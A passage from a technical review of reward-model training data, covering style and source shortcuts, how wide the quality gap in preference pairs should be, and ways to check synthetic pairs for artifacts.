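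In PRISM, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs when a generally preferred model had written the rejected response. The drop was only moderate for such pairs in the training data. The reward models seem to have learned that some models usually write better responses, and to have memorised the exceptions. They also did worse when the same model had written both responses, especially on pairs they had trained on.

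Community Alignment used a single writer but still had artifacts. The reward models had more trouble with unseen pairs from users who had no more than a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Controlling for the writer may still leave cues from other parts of the data collection.

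Easy pairs also strongly influenced the reward models. PRISM's users rated responses from 1 to 100, and the gap between two ratings shows how strongly they preferred one. The reward models did better on training pairs as this gap grew, but on unseen pairs the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. The models had learned to separate the scores of obvious pairs they had seen, but not to recognise obvious pairs in general. PRISM's training loss used the size of the gap, which may explain part of this result, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use it.

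The experiment may exaggerate how much reward models memorise in practice. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although performance on held-out data was best after one. Their main models had only a billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with three billion gave similar results. The analysis finds only associations, so it can't prove that the writer's style caused a particular score.

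### Features that many writers share

A reward model may rely on habits common to many language models instead of recognising one writer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite a response to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so general traces of rewriting could not easily distinguish one from the other.

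People judged 100 such pairs for each feature. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people often did too, so reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of the list pairs. Their disagreement rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. The average correlation between the five features and the preferred response was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

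In the reward models' training data, people more often chose responses with some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The imbalance for jargon is small compared with the reward models' strong preference for it, so training may have amplified it. Some of the preference may also have come from the base models.

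The direction of a bias can change with the training data. In a test on school maths problems, Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured verbose solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to prevent this, favoured short solutions instead and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduced the biases with synthetic negatives. It took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and trained reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four points each for lists and sycophancy.

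These new pairs contain a source cue of their own, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses. Learning only to penalise rewritten text would not have produced the improvement, because both responses in the test pairs were rewrites. But the reward models could still have learned to recognise the way GPT-4o adds jargon rather than jargon in general.

### A controlled experiment with a search model

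To test whether source cues reduce accuracy, researchers need to change the source of the negatives and keep the rest of the training the same. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this with a retriever based on Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets: mMARCO-zh (Chinese web search), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The scores below are NDCG@10, which measures how close the relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results. A perfect score is 100.

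| Negatives for each query | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only, simple prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

The retriever learned far more from random documents than from machine-written passages meant to be difficult. This would make sense if it had learned to recognise the source of a document instead of its relevance. When every negative is machine-written and every relevant document comes from the real collection, the retriever can minimise its loss by learning to reject machine writing. That rule can't rank the test documents, which all come from the real collection. Random documents are easy to reject, but they come from the same source as the relevant ones, so the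 main difference between them is relevance. The training sets with only generated negatives also had fewer negatives per query, but that is unlikely to explain scores of zero.

Adding three generated negatives to 15 mined ones helped slightly on mMARCO-zh and hurt on the other three datasets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the mixture did worse than random documents.

The researchers also tracked how the retriever treated each type of negative during training. The weight of a negative in the loss is

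w = e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(s/τ) over the relevant document and all the negatives

where s is the document's similarity to the query and τ is a constant. A high weight means that the retriever still finds the negative hard to reject. At the start, the average generated negative had a weight of 0.058, about a third more than a mined one. By the 80th checkpoint, its weight had fallen to 0.00004, less than half a percent of a mined negative's. The mined negatives remained difficult.

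Zhang and colleagues argue that the generated negatives continued to interfere with training, which would explain why the mixture did worse than mined negatives alone. The gradient is the direction and size of the change an example would make to the model. The gradients from generated negatives grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of those from mined ones. At first they also pointed largely against the gradient from the relevant document, with a cosine of −0.73, but this weakened to −0.24. The researchers interpret this change in direction as a move from learning relevance to learning the source.

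The gradient sizes are hard to reconcile with the weights. In this loss, the gradient through a negative is proportional to its weight, so a negative with a tiny weight should normally have a tiny gradient. The gradient sizes would make more sense if the researchers measured them before applying the weights, but then those sizes would not show how much the generated negatives changed the model. In another comparison in the same paper, the gradients from generated negatives were only 0.58 times as large as those from mined ones at the 100th checkpoint. The fall in weight and the lower search scores are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the gradient sizes.

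### Making the source harder to detect

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CausalNeg, changes both the generated negatives and the training. To generate the negatives, a language model lists the requirements that a relevant document meets, then writes negatives that each break exactly one. For the query "How many people visited the Louvre in 2019?", a negative could give the figure for another museum, describe the Louvre's budget, or give the number of visitors in 2017. The language model also sees real documents from the collection so it can imitate their style.

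The second part adds a term to the loss:

extra loss = −H + (G − 3/18)²

G is the combined probability of the three generated negatives when the similarities of all 18 negatives are converted into probabilities. The squared term keeps G close to 3/18, the share the three would have if the source made no difference. H, the entropy of the split among the three, is high when their probabilities are similar. The extra loss adjusts only the representations of the generated negatives, not those of the query or the mined negatives.

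The paper describes the entropy term as spreading the generated negatives over a range of similarities, but entropy is highest when all three negatives are equally similar to the query. The squared term probably does more to hide the source, because it stops the retriever from giving the whole group very low scores.

CausalNeg scored higher than mined negatives alone on all four datasets, by 1.9 points on average. The TriviaQA results show the effect of each part of CausalNeg.

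| Generated negatives added to 15 mined ones | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.75 | – |
| Simple prompt | 53.16 | 57.11 |
| One requirement broken | 57.61 | 59.02 |

With the simple prompt, changing only the loss raised the score by almost four points, so the poor content of the generated negatives can't explain all the harm they did in ordinary training. This is the study's most direct evidence that the retriever had used them in the wrong way.

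Better writing alone did not remove the source cue. On the Chinese queries, the new method reduced the share of generated negatives in separate clusters from 24 to 3 percent. But a retriever trained only on these improved negatives still scored 34.58 on mMARCO-zh, about half the score with random documents as negatives, and close to zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A trained model can apparently detect traces that a clustering algorithm misses, so a cluster plot without separate groups doesn't show that the source is hidden.

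### How closely a search model resembles a reward model

Retrievers and reward models learn in similar ways. If a query has only one negative, the retriever's loss is

−log σ((s_relevant − s_negative) / τ)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the difference in scores divided by a constant, so a model trained with it can also use a response's source to score it.

However, the source cue in the retrieval experiment was unusually strong. When the negatives were all machine-written, real documents appeared only as positives, and the test contained only real documents. In preference data, language models often write both responses, so the sources are harder to tell apart. A reward model may also later score responses from the same writers, and the cue would then remain partly useful.

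A reward model also processes the prompt and response together, whereas a retriever usually encodes the query and document separately and compares the results. Processing them together makes it easier to check whether a response follows an instruction or contains an error, so a large reward model should have less need for a shortcut than a small retriever.

The experiment is good evidence that source cues can interfere with this type of training, but it does not show how much accuracy a reward model would lose. It is most relevant to datasets in which people wrote the chosen responses and a model wrote the rejected ones.

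### The cost for reward models

For reward models, the evidence that the source cue reduces accuracy is less direct. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models were less accurate when the worse response came from a writer whose responses were usually preferred, as the fourth premise predicts. But they did not train a comparable reward model without the source cue, so their results can't show how many errors the cue added.

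A shared lineage helps in reinforcement learning, which is another clue to whether reward models learn the quality or the source of a response. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model that initially averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Two of the reward models they used had the same training data and settings but different base models.

| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | After reinforcement learning |
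|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward model was better at choosing among 16 responses from the same Tulu model, but training with it barely improved the chatbot. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to a model's style could explain part of the benefit of a shared base model. The two base models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of style. A more direct test would add a known prefix to the training data and check whether the reward model's scores depend on it.

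### From inserted errors to natural ones

Inserting errors into good answers keeps the writer constant, but the wrong answers then differ in source because only they have been edited. A reward model could learn to spot edited text and still miss the mistakes that models make on their own.

When Malik and colleagues built the factual part of RewardBench 2, they found that it was hardest for reward models when all the wrong responses were ordinary errors, and easier when some or all came from models told to make subtle errors. The reward models may have recognised the style of the deliberate errors, or those errors may have been more obvious. Either way, accuracy on deliberate errors is likely to overstate accuracy on ordinary ones.

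Training on inserted errors can still help. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) worked with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

1. A program generates a chain of logical steps and proves that each one is valid.
2. It changes one step so that it no longer follows from the earlier ones.
3. It recalculates all the later steps, so the rest of the solution is consistent with the error.
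4. A translation step turns both chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

The third step avoids the contradictions that a careless edit leaves behind, and the fourth reduces differences in wording.

Chi and Wang then had Llama 3.1 8B write eight solutions to each logic problem in a set and used the process reward model to choose one. Average accuracy was 59.1 percent, compared with 52.8 percent when the untrained base model chose. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 61.5 percent. The base models' own attempts contained natural errors, so some of what the process reward models learned did transfer to such errors. The advantage over models trained on other process data was smaller, as the best of these reached 57.5 percent with Llama and 61.0 percent with Qwen.

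Transfer to mathematics was much weaker. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, the average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. F1 combines two accuracy rates into a score out of 100. Part of the gain may come from learning how to do the task at all, since the base model started so low. The subject also changed from logic to mathematics, so the low final score can't be attributed entirely to the difference between inserted and natural errors.

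High accuracy on planted errors is not enough to show transfer. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, corrupted steps in logic problems and searched for the combination of true and false labels that best fitted the known final answer. Their method labelled 91 to 96 percent of the steps correctly, depending on the language model, but a reward model usually has to judge a response without knowing the final answer.

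### Evidence against the argument

Synthetic negatives don't always damage a search model. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) replaced mined negatives with passages written by GPT-5 and tested the resulting models on 12 medical and general search tasks. With training on the full dataset, average NDCG@10 rose from 59.1 to 60.0 for Qwen3, from 60.0 to 60.5 for Gemma and from 62.1 to 62.9 for Phi-4.

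Training separate retrievers on four parts of the data and comparing the best one with each type of negative gave mixed results. The score rose by 0.9 points for Qwen3 and 0.7 for Gemma, but fell by 0.6 for Phi-4 and 0.5 for Mistral. These differences are all small, and there was no collapse like the one in the other experiment.

The training design probably explains much of the contrast. For each query, Khattab and colleagues' loss uses one generated negative and also treats the relevant passages for other queries in the same batch as negatives. The retriever can't reject those passages by their source, so it has to learn relevance. Language models also generated 431,000 of the roughly 1.4 million training pairs, so machine-written text was probably less closely tied to the negative label.

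Using the source of a response is sometimes reasonable. Some models write better answers than others, so their style contains information about quality. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models' preference for particular writers correlated with people's preferences.

Suppose model A writes the better response in 80 percent of its pairs with model B. In one pair, the content alone suggests a 70 percent chance that B's response is better. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a judge can combine them by adding their log odds:

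ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.54

This gives A's response a 63 percent chance of being better, so a careful judge would still choose A. If the content favoured B with 90 percent probability, the judge should choose B. A reward model that always chose A would be right about 80 percent of the time but would ignore even strong evidence from the content.

During reinforcement learning, all the responses come from the model in training, so the 80 percent figure no longer helps the reward model identify the better response. If the reward model still gives extra points for A's style, those points reward only imitation of A.

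## How large the quality gap in a pair should be

The *quality gap* is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, and researchers disagree about how large it should be. A large gap is the simplest way to make sure that the rejected response is worse. But a reward model can then rank the pair correctly by almost any rule, including one based on the writer's style, so it learns little about quality. With a small gap, the model can learn a finer distinction, but the label is more likely to be wrong.

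### How hard a pair pulls on the model

The *margin* of a pair is the difference between its two scores, m = r_chosen − r_rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula converts it into p = σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the order in the label. The loss is −ln p. The slope of −ln p is −1/p and the slope of σ is p(1 − p), so

slope of the loss = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

Training therefore pulls the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − p.

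The pair's statistical information is how much we can expect to learn from its label before we see it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the label confirms the expected order with probability p and pulls with a strength of 1 − p. It contradicts that order with probability 1 − p and pulls the other way with a strength of p. The average squared pull is

information = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

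| Margin | p | Pull, 1 − p | Information, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

One pair with a margin of −3 pulls on the reward model as hard as eight pairs with a margin of 2, or about 140 with a margin of 5. The reward model may score a confident falsehood well above the right answer, in which case it needs the correction. Or its ranking may be right and the label wrong. The pull is 0.95 in both cases, so you can't tell from the loss alone whether a pair is hard or mislabelled.

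The pull also doesn't depend on how much better the chosen response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs. The model gives the correct order a probability of about 50 percent in a pair with a large difference in reward, and 8 percent in a pair with a negligible one. The pulls are 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible difference has almost twice the effect. To correct this, the paper weights each pair by its reward gap, which requires a trustworthy measure of that gap.

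A strong pull doesn't always produce a large change in the model. If the score is a weighted sum of the features φ in the model's last layer, the change to the weights is proportional to

(1 − p) × (φ_chosen − φ_rejected)

Suppose a near miss has a margin of 0 and its two responses are only 0.1 apart in the model's features, while an easier pair has a margin of 2 and a distance of 1. The near miss changes the model's weights by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the easier pair changes them by 0.12. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that smaller updates for similar responses are useful for near-duplicates, which contain little to learn, but harmful for pairs such as correct code and subtly flawed code. It therefore gives more weight in training to pairs whose responses have similar features. This could also amplify near-duplicates, but the datasets it used contained few of them.

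### The exam rule

The Fisher information of an exam item also contains p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. If test-takers can't get the item right by guessing, it is therefore most informative when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. Similarly, the most informative pair for a reward model is one where it gives each answer about an even chance of being the better one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

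*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for agents, applies a version of this rule. It used three small models to sort pairs by difficulty and kept mainly those of medium difficulty. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for other models.

For training, the distance between the features matters too. In Shen, Sun and Ton's formula, the information in a set of pairs is

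I = Σ (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ × p(1 − p)

This is a matrix because a set can be informative about some features but not others. Choosing only pairs with p near 0.5 could give a developer hundreds of pairs that all test the same distinction. The researchers prefer D-optimal design, which chooses the set whose matrix has the largest determinant. This favours pairs that are both uncertain and varied.

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods of choosing which pairs to label, using responses from three language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on the chosen pairs and checked how well it ranked 500 new responses per prompt. D-optimal design and a variant of it gave the best and most stable results. Choosing the most uncertain pairs or those with the widest predicted quality gap gave worse results. An existing reward model supplied all the labels,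 so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods work when human labellers make mistakes.

### Three causes of a wide gap

A model can learn very different things from two pairs with the same score gap. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the chosen response is "Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." A judge might give each of these rejected responses a low score.

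| Cause of the gap | Rejected response | What is enough to rank the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Better content | "Boil it for about three minutes, then cool it in cold water." | Knowing how long eggs take |
| Different style | "ten mins then cold water, obviously" | Disliking rudeness or lower case |
| Different topic | "Tap the egg on the counter and peel it under running water." | Noticing that the response is about peeling |

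Only the first pair tests knowledge of cooking times. The other two can be useful if the developer wants to teach politeness or relevance, but widening their gaps would not teach a reward model anything about cooking eggs.

In some datasets, the paired responses differ mostly in style. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a set of code pairs in which the two responses often differ only in whether they include inline comments. Models can react strongly to such differences. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1.

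Training a reward model on pairs whose responses differ in topic can make it less accurate. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models that judge responses about images. When the negatives came from other images, accuracy on a benchmark of preference pairs fell below that of the untrained model. Accuracy improved when the negatives kept the same image and changed something smaller. A model can reject a response about the wrong image without checking any details, but the benchmark's pairs presumably require checking them.

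### The case for close pairs

A near miss removes most of the easy ways to rank a pair. To create wrong steps for training models that score each step of a solution, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) takes a later step from a solution and presents it as the next one. In a problem about a discount and a sales tax, for example, the final price might appear before the solution has calculated the tax. The step has the right topic and style and may even be true, so the model has to judge whether it follows from what came before. This method expanded about 26,000 labelled pairs to roughly 220,000 without more human labelling. The paper rejects steps from other problems because they are often too easy, and warns that edited steps can contain artifacts.

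In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) selected close pairs from four existing datasets. They used a model already trained with DPO to calculate the difference between the DPO scores of the two responses in each pair, and kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest differences. They trained reward models and policies on these pairs. Their selection beat five other methods that kept the same amount of data, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 percent of cases.

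The proposed explanation is that both the pull and the uncertainty are greatest when the gap is zero, provided no gaps are negative. But the method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so pairs that the selecting model puts in the wrong order come first. If 5 percent of the pairs in a dataset have negative gaps, they make up half of the selected 10 percent. The results support the method on these datasets but don't establish that pairs with gaps near zero are the reason it works.

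There is also evidence against keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses against lists of requirements. Keeping only the 10 percent of pairs with the largest score differences sharply reduced performance on two tests of instruction following. Some of that drop may come from having far fewer pairs.

### The case for wide gaps

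A wider gap makes the label more likely to be correct. Suppose a judge's estimate of the difference between two responses has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the true gap is half a point, the judge puts the responses in the wrong order 31 percent of the time. With a gap of three points, this happens about once in 740 pairs. Close pairs are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from language models.

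Wrong labels also make a model less decisive about pairs with correct labels. If people prefer one kind of response 95 percent of the time, the best-fitting margin is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Reversing a random 10 percent of the labels lowers the observed preference to 86 percent and the margin to 1.8. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call the general effect "parameter shrinkage" and argue that choosing pairs with wide margins counteracts it. They trained policies on the 10 percent of UltraFeedback with the widest margins and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. These policies scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than policies trained on the whole dataset.

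This is almost the opposite of Qi, Xu and Jin's selection, although both teams used UltraFeedback. Part of the reason may be that "gap" can mean different things. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between margins from an external reward model and those from DPO scores, so a pair can have a wide gap by one measure and a narrow or even reversed gap by the other. They therefore gave low priority to any pair with a small margin on either measure. But both teams used DPO scores, so the choice of measure can't fully explain their different conclusions. They also used different models to select pairs and different comparison methods.

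Experiments that keep the number of pairs constant are easier to interpret. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, and the model performed better when the gap was wider. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also used 5,000 pairs per group. Training on pairs with gaps of at least three points led to scores 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than training on pairs with a gap of one. The paper attributes this to scoring mistakes by the language models that rated the responses, because such mistakes are less likely to reverse the order of a pair when the gap is wide.

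The widest gap is not necessarily the best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. It marked seven positions in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. It then paired these positions in every possible way to make 21 datasets, which it used to train four models.

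The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with a response two below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about three points lower, although it produced the lowest training loss. The researchers suspect overfitting. When the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the chosen one, and both were above average, the win rate was 34.63 percent.

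### When a pair is too hard

Some pairs may be too hard for a model to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, treating a high loss as a sign of difficulty. Training new models on only the easiest 50 to 60 percent of pairs worked better than using all of them, for four models and two datasets. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, also report that filtering out the hardest, most ambiguous pairs consistently improved results over DPO.

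The obvious explanation is that many difficult pairs have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which did not help. This is evidence that most of those labels were right, but many could still have been wrong. If a quarter were wrong, for example, reversing all of them would leave three-quarters wrong.

Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. The best share of the data to use rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels should not help a larger model, so at least some of the difficult pairs probably contained something the smaller model could not learn. A developer who uses a small model to remove hard pairs may therefore discard pairs that a larger model could use.

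### Using the rejected response to filter prompts

A poor rejected response can indicate a poor prompt. *R.I.P.* (Rejecting Instruction Preferences; Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removes prompts instead of replacing responses. A model answers each prompt 64 times, and a reward model picks the best and worst answers. The method keeps a prompt only if its worst answer is longer and better than the median worst answer and the gap between its best and worst answers is smaller than the median gap. The idea is that unclear prompts produce bad and highly varied answers.

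The filtering kept 4,538 of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, and the share of low-quality prompts fell from 22.9 to 8.9 percent. A policy trained on the remaining prompts had a win rate of 57.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4 percent for one trained on all 20,000. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, the same kind of filtering raised the win rate from 25.2 to 34.6 percent.

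The gaps these results seem to favour are small only compared with those of other prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 answers are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, which is wider than the best pairing in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Yu and colleagues also tried keeping all the prompts and taking the rejected answer from the bottom quarter instead of using the worst one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed, at 48.2 percent, so removing prompts seems to explain the improvement there. On two other benchmarks, the less extreme rejected answers alone produced more than half of the gain.

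### Learning from the difference between two models

Another way to vary the gap is to pair responses from different models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average ratings. The paper then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each dataset with DPO and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

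Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairs from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models raised the policy's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The policy's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, had raised it to 63.0. A policy can therefore learn from the difference between chosen and rejected responses even when the chosen ones are no better than what it can already write.

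Two of the datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. The researchers suggest that the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own, so training against them suppressed good behaviour. The threshold of 0.55 is an average over a whole dataset, which could mix wide, close and mislabelled pairs, so it is not a rule for accepting or rejecting an individual pair.

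Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, separate the gap between two models from the gap within a single pair. They trained Nemotron 8B on maths problems, always taking the rejected solutions from the small model s1-3B and varying the model that wrote the chosen ones. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions made little difference to maths scores but steadily improved results in science and coding. It also widened the gap within pairs, which rose from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron 49B on a five-point scale for whether each step follows from the last.

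The next experiment tested whether the chosen solution has to be correct. The 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote all the solutions in four datasets, which covered the same 3,500 problems.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

All four datasets raised maths scores, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. The usual arrangement, in which correct answers are preferred over incorrect ones, did best. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the policy learned came from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. In another test, the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500.

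The gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points are small and may have causes other than better reasoning. Training still helped when both solutions were correct and the same model wrote them, even though such pairs may have no consistent quality gap. Some of the improvement may come from further training on maths solutions, regardless of which one is marked as better.

### What helps a policy may not help a reward model

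Both delta studies trained policies and tested how well they answered questions, but neither tested whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would judge well. These two uses differ most clearly for pairs that mark an incorrect solution as better than a correct one. A policy trained on such pairs became slightly better at maths, but a reward model that learned their labels would score wrong answers above correct ones.

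Training on close pairs with DPO can make the better response less likely. DPO increases the difference between the two responses' scores, but it can do so while making both responses less likely, a problem called *likelihood displacement*. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a tenth of its original value, the DPO margin rises by 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.16, with β at 0.1, so the loss falls. Pang and colleagues found that close pairs were still useful when the policy simply learned to imitate the chosen response. Likelihood displacement can't happen in a reward model, because it produces scores instead of text.

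The evidence from policies is therefore a poor reason to remove close pairs from a reward model's training data. Direct evidence is limited, but Qi, Xu and Jin's reward models did well with small gaps, and Shen, Sun and Ton's did best with a varied set of moderately uncertain pairs. Wrong labels are a risk for reward models too, but mainly when the labels come from a judge's scores. Even when the gap is small, a label can be reliable if an inserted error has been confirmed or a program has checked both final answers.

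## Checking and correcting a set of synthetic pairs

The partial-input test can show that the answers alone predict the label. It doesn't show whether the predictive cue is a writer's style, or whether a finished reward model relies on it. To find out, a developer needs a trained model, a second dataset or both. A developer who finds a problem can change the pairs or how the reward model learns from them.

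### Predicting who wrote a response

In *source prediction*, a developer trains a classifier to identify which generator produced each response, then tests it on responses to new prompts. If four generators each produced a quarter of the responses, random guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. An accuracy of 90 percent means the generators' styles are easy to recognise, which matters only if the generator also predicts the label.

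If one model, A, wrote all the better responses and another, B, wrote all the worse ones, the classifier may be detecting quality instead of style. To check, the developer can have both models answer new questions, keep the questions that both got right, and train the classifier on those answers. If it can still tell the two models apart, it is using something other than correctness. The reward model can then score the same answers. Consistently higher scores for A suggest that the reward model has learned to prefer A's style, although A's correct answers could also be more complete. Low classifier accuracy is only weak evidence that style isn't a problem, because a large reward model may detect differences that a small classifier misses.

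*Holding out a generator* tests whether a reward model's accuracy depends on having seen responses from a particular generator. Suppose four models wrote the rejected responses. The developer trains a reward model on pairs from three of them, and it correctly ranks 88 percent of new pairs from those three but only 71 percent of pairs from the fourth. The reward model may have learned the first three models' traces, or the fourth model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Training a second reward model on the same number of pairs, drawn from all four models, helps distinguish these explanations. If it also scores about 71 percent on new pairs from the fourth model, that model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

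The check misses any habit that all four models share and any shortcut based on the chosen responses. If a single model wrote all the chosen responses, the reward model can keep preferring that model's style no matter which rejected responses the developer holds out. The developer should therefore use more than one writer for the chosen responses too.

### Changing the style or the prompt

A developer can also have a model rewrite a response in a different style without changing its content, then check whether the reward model ranks it differently. The rewriting model also introduces unintended differences, so comparing two of its rewrites, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, is safer than comparing a rewrite with the original.

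In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with responses to requests for help. They had a model lengthen each chosen response and then shorten the long version. An ordinary reward model scored 24.6 percent on these pairs, presumably preferring the long version in the rest. A model trained with their method, CARP, scored 48.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if length made no difference. In a second comparison, both versions were long but one drifted off topic. The ordinary model preferred the on-topic version only half the time, and the CARP model preferred it 64.2 percent of the time.

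Rewriting can accidentally change the content. A shortened answer may lose a necessary step, and the reward model should then give it a lower score. Someone has to read a sample of the rewrites before the developer can trust the result.

Another check keeps both responses and replaces the prompt with an unrelated one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that a preference under the wrong prompt helps estimate how much artifacts contribute. Unlike the partial-input test, this check examines the finished reward model directly. But some preferences should stay the same, because some answers are bad whatever the prompt. An unrelated prompt is also an unusual input that may push all the scores closer together, so a small margin doesn't prove that the reward model normally relies on the prompt.

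### Testing on ordinary mistakes

All these checks look for possible causes of failure in the reward model. The developer can measure the result directly by testing whether the reward model recognises natural errors, which are mistakes that nobody planted. To build this test, the developer samples answers from the chatbot that the reward model will train, has people or a program check them, and pairs right answers with wrong ones.

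High accuracy on planted errors can't replace this test, because reward models were more accurate on planted errors than on natural ones in RewardBench 2's factual questions. But natural errors can also have their own cues, such as the greater length of failed agent runs.

### Adding responses from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) is an early method for making artifacts less useful during training. Liu and colleagues combine each prompt with its own chosen and rejected responses and those of two other prompts picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs, which are labeled as follows.

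- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, so the label is a tie.

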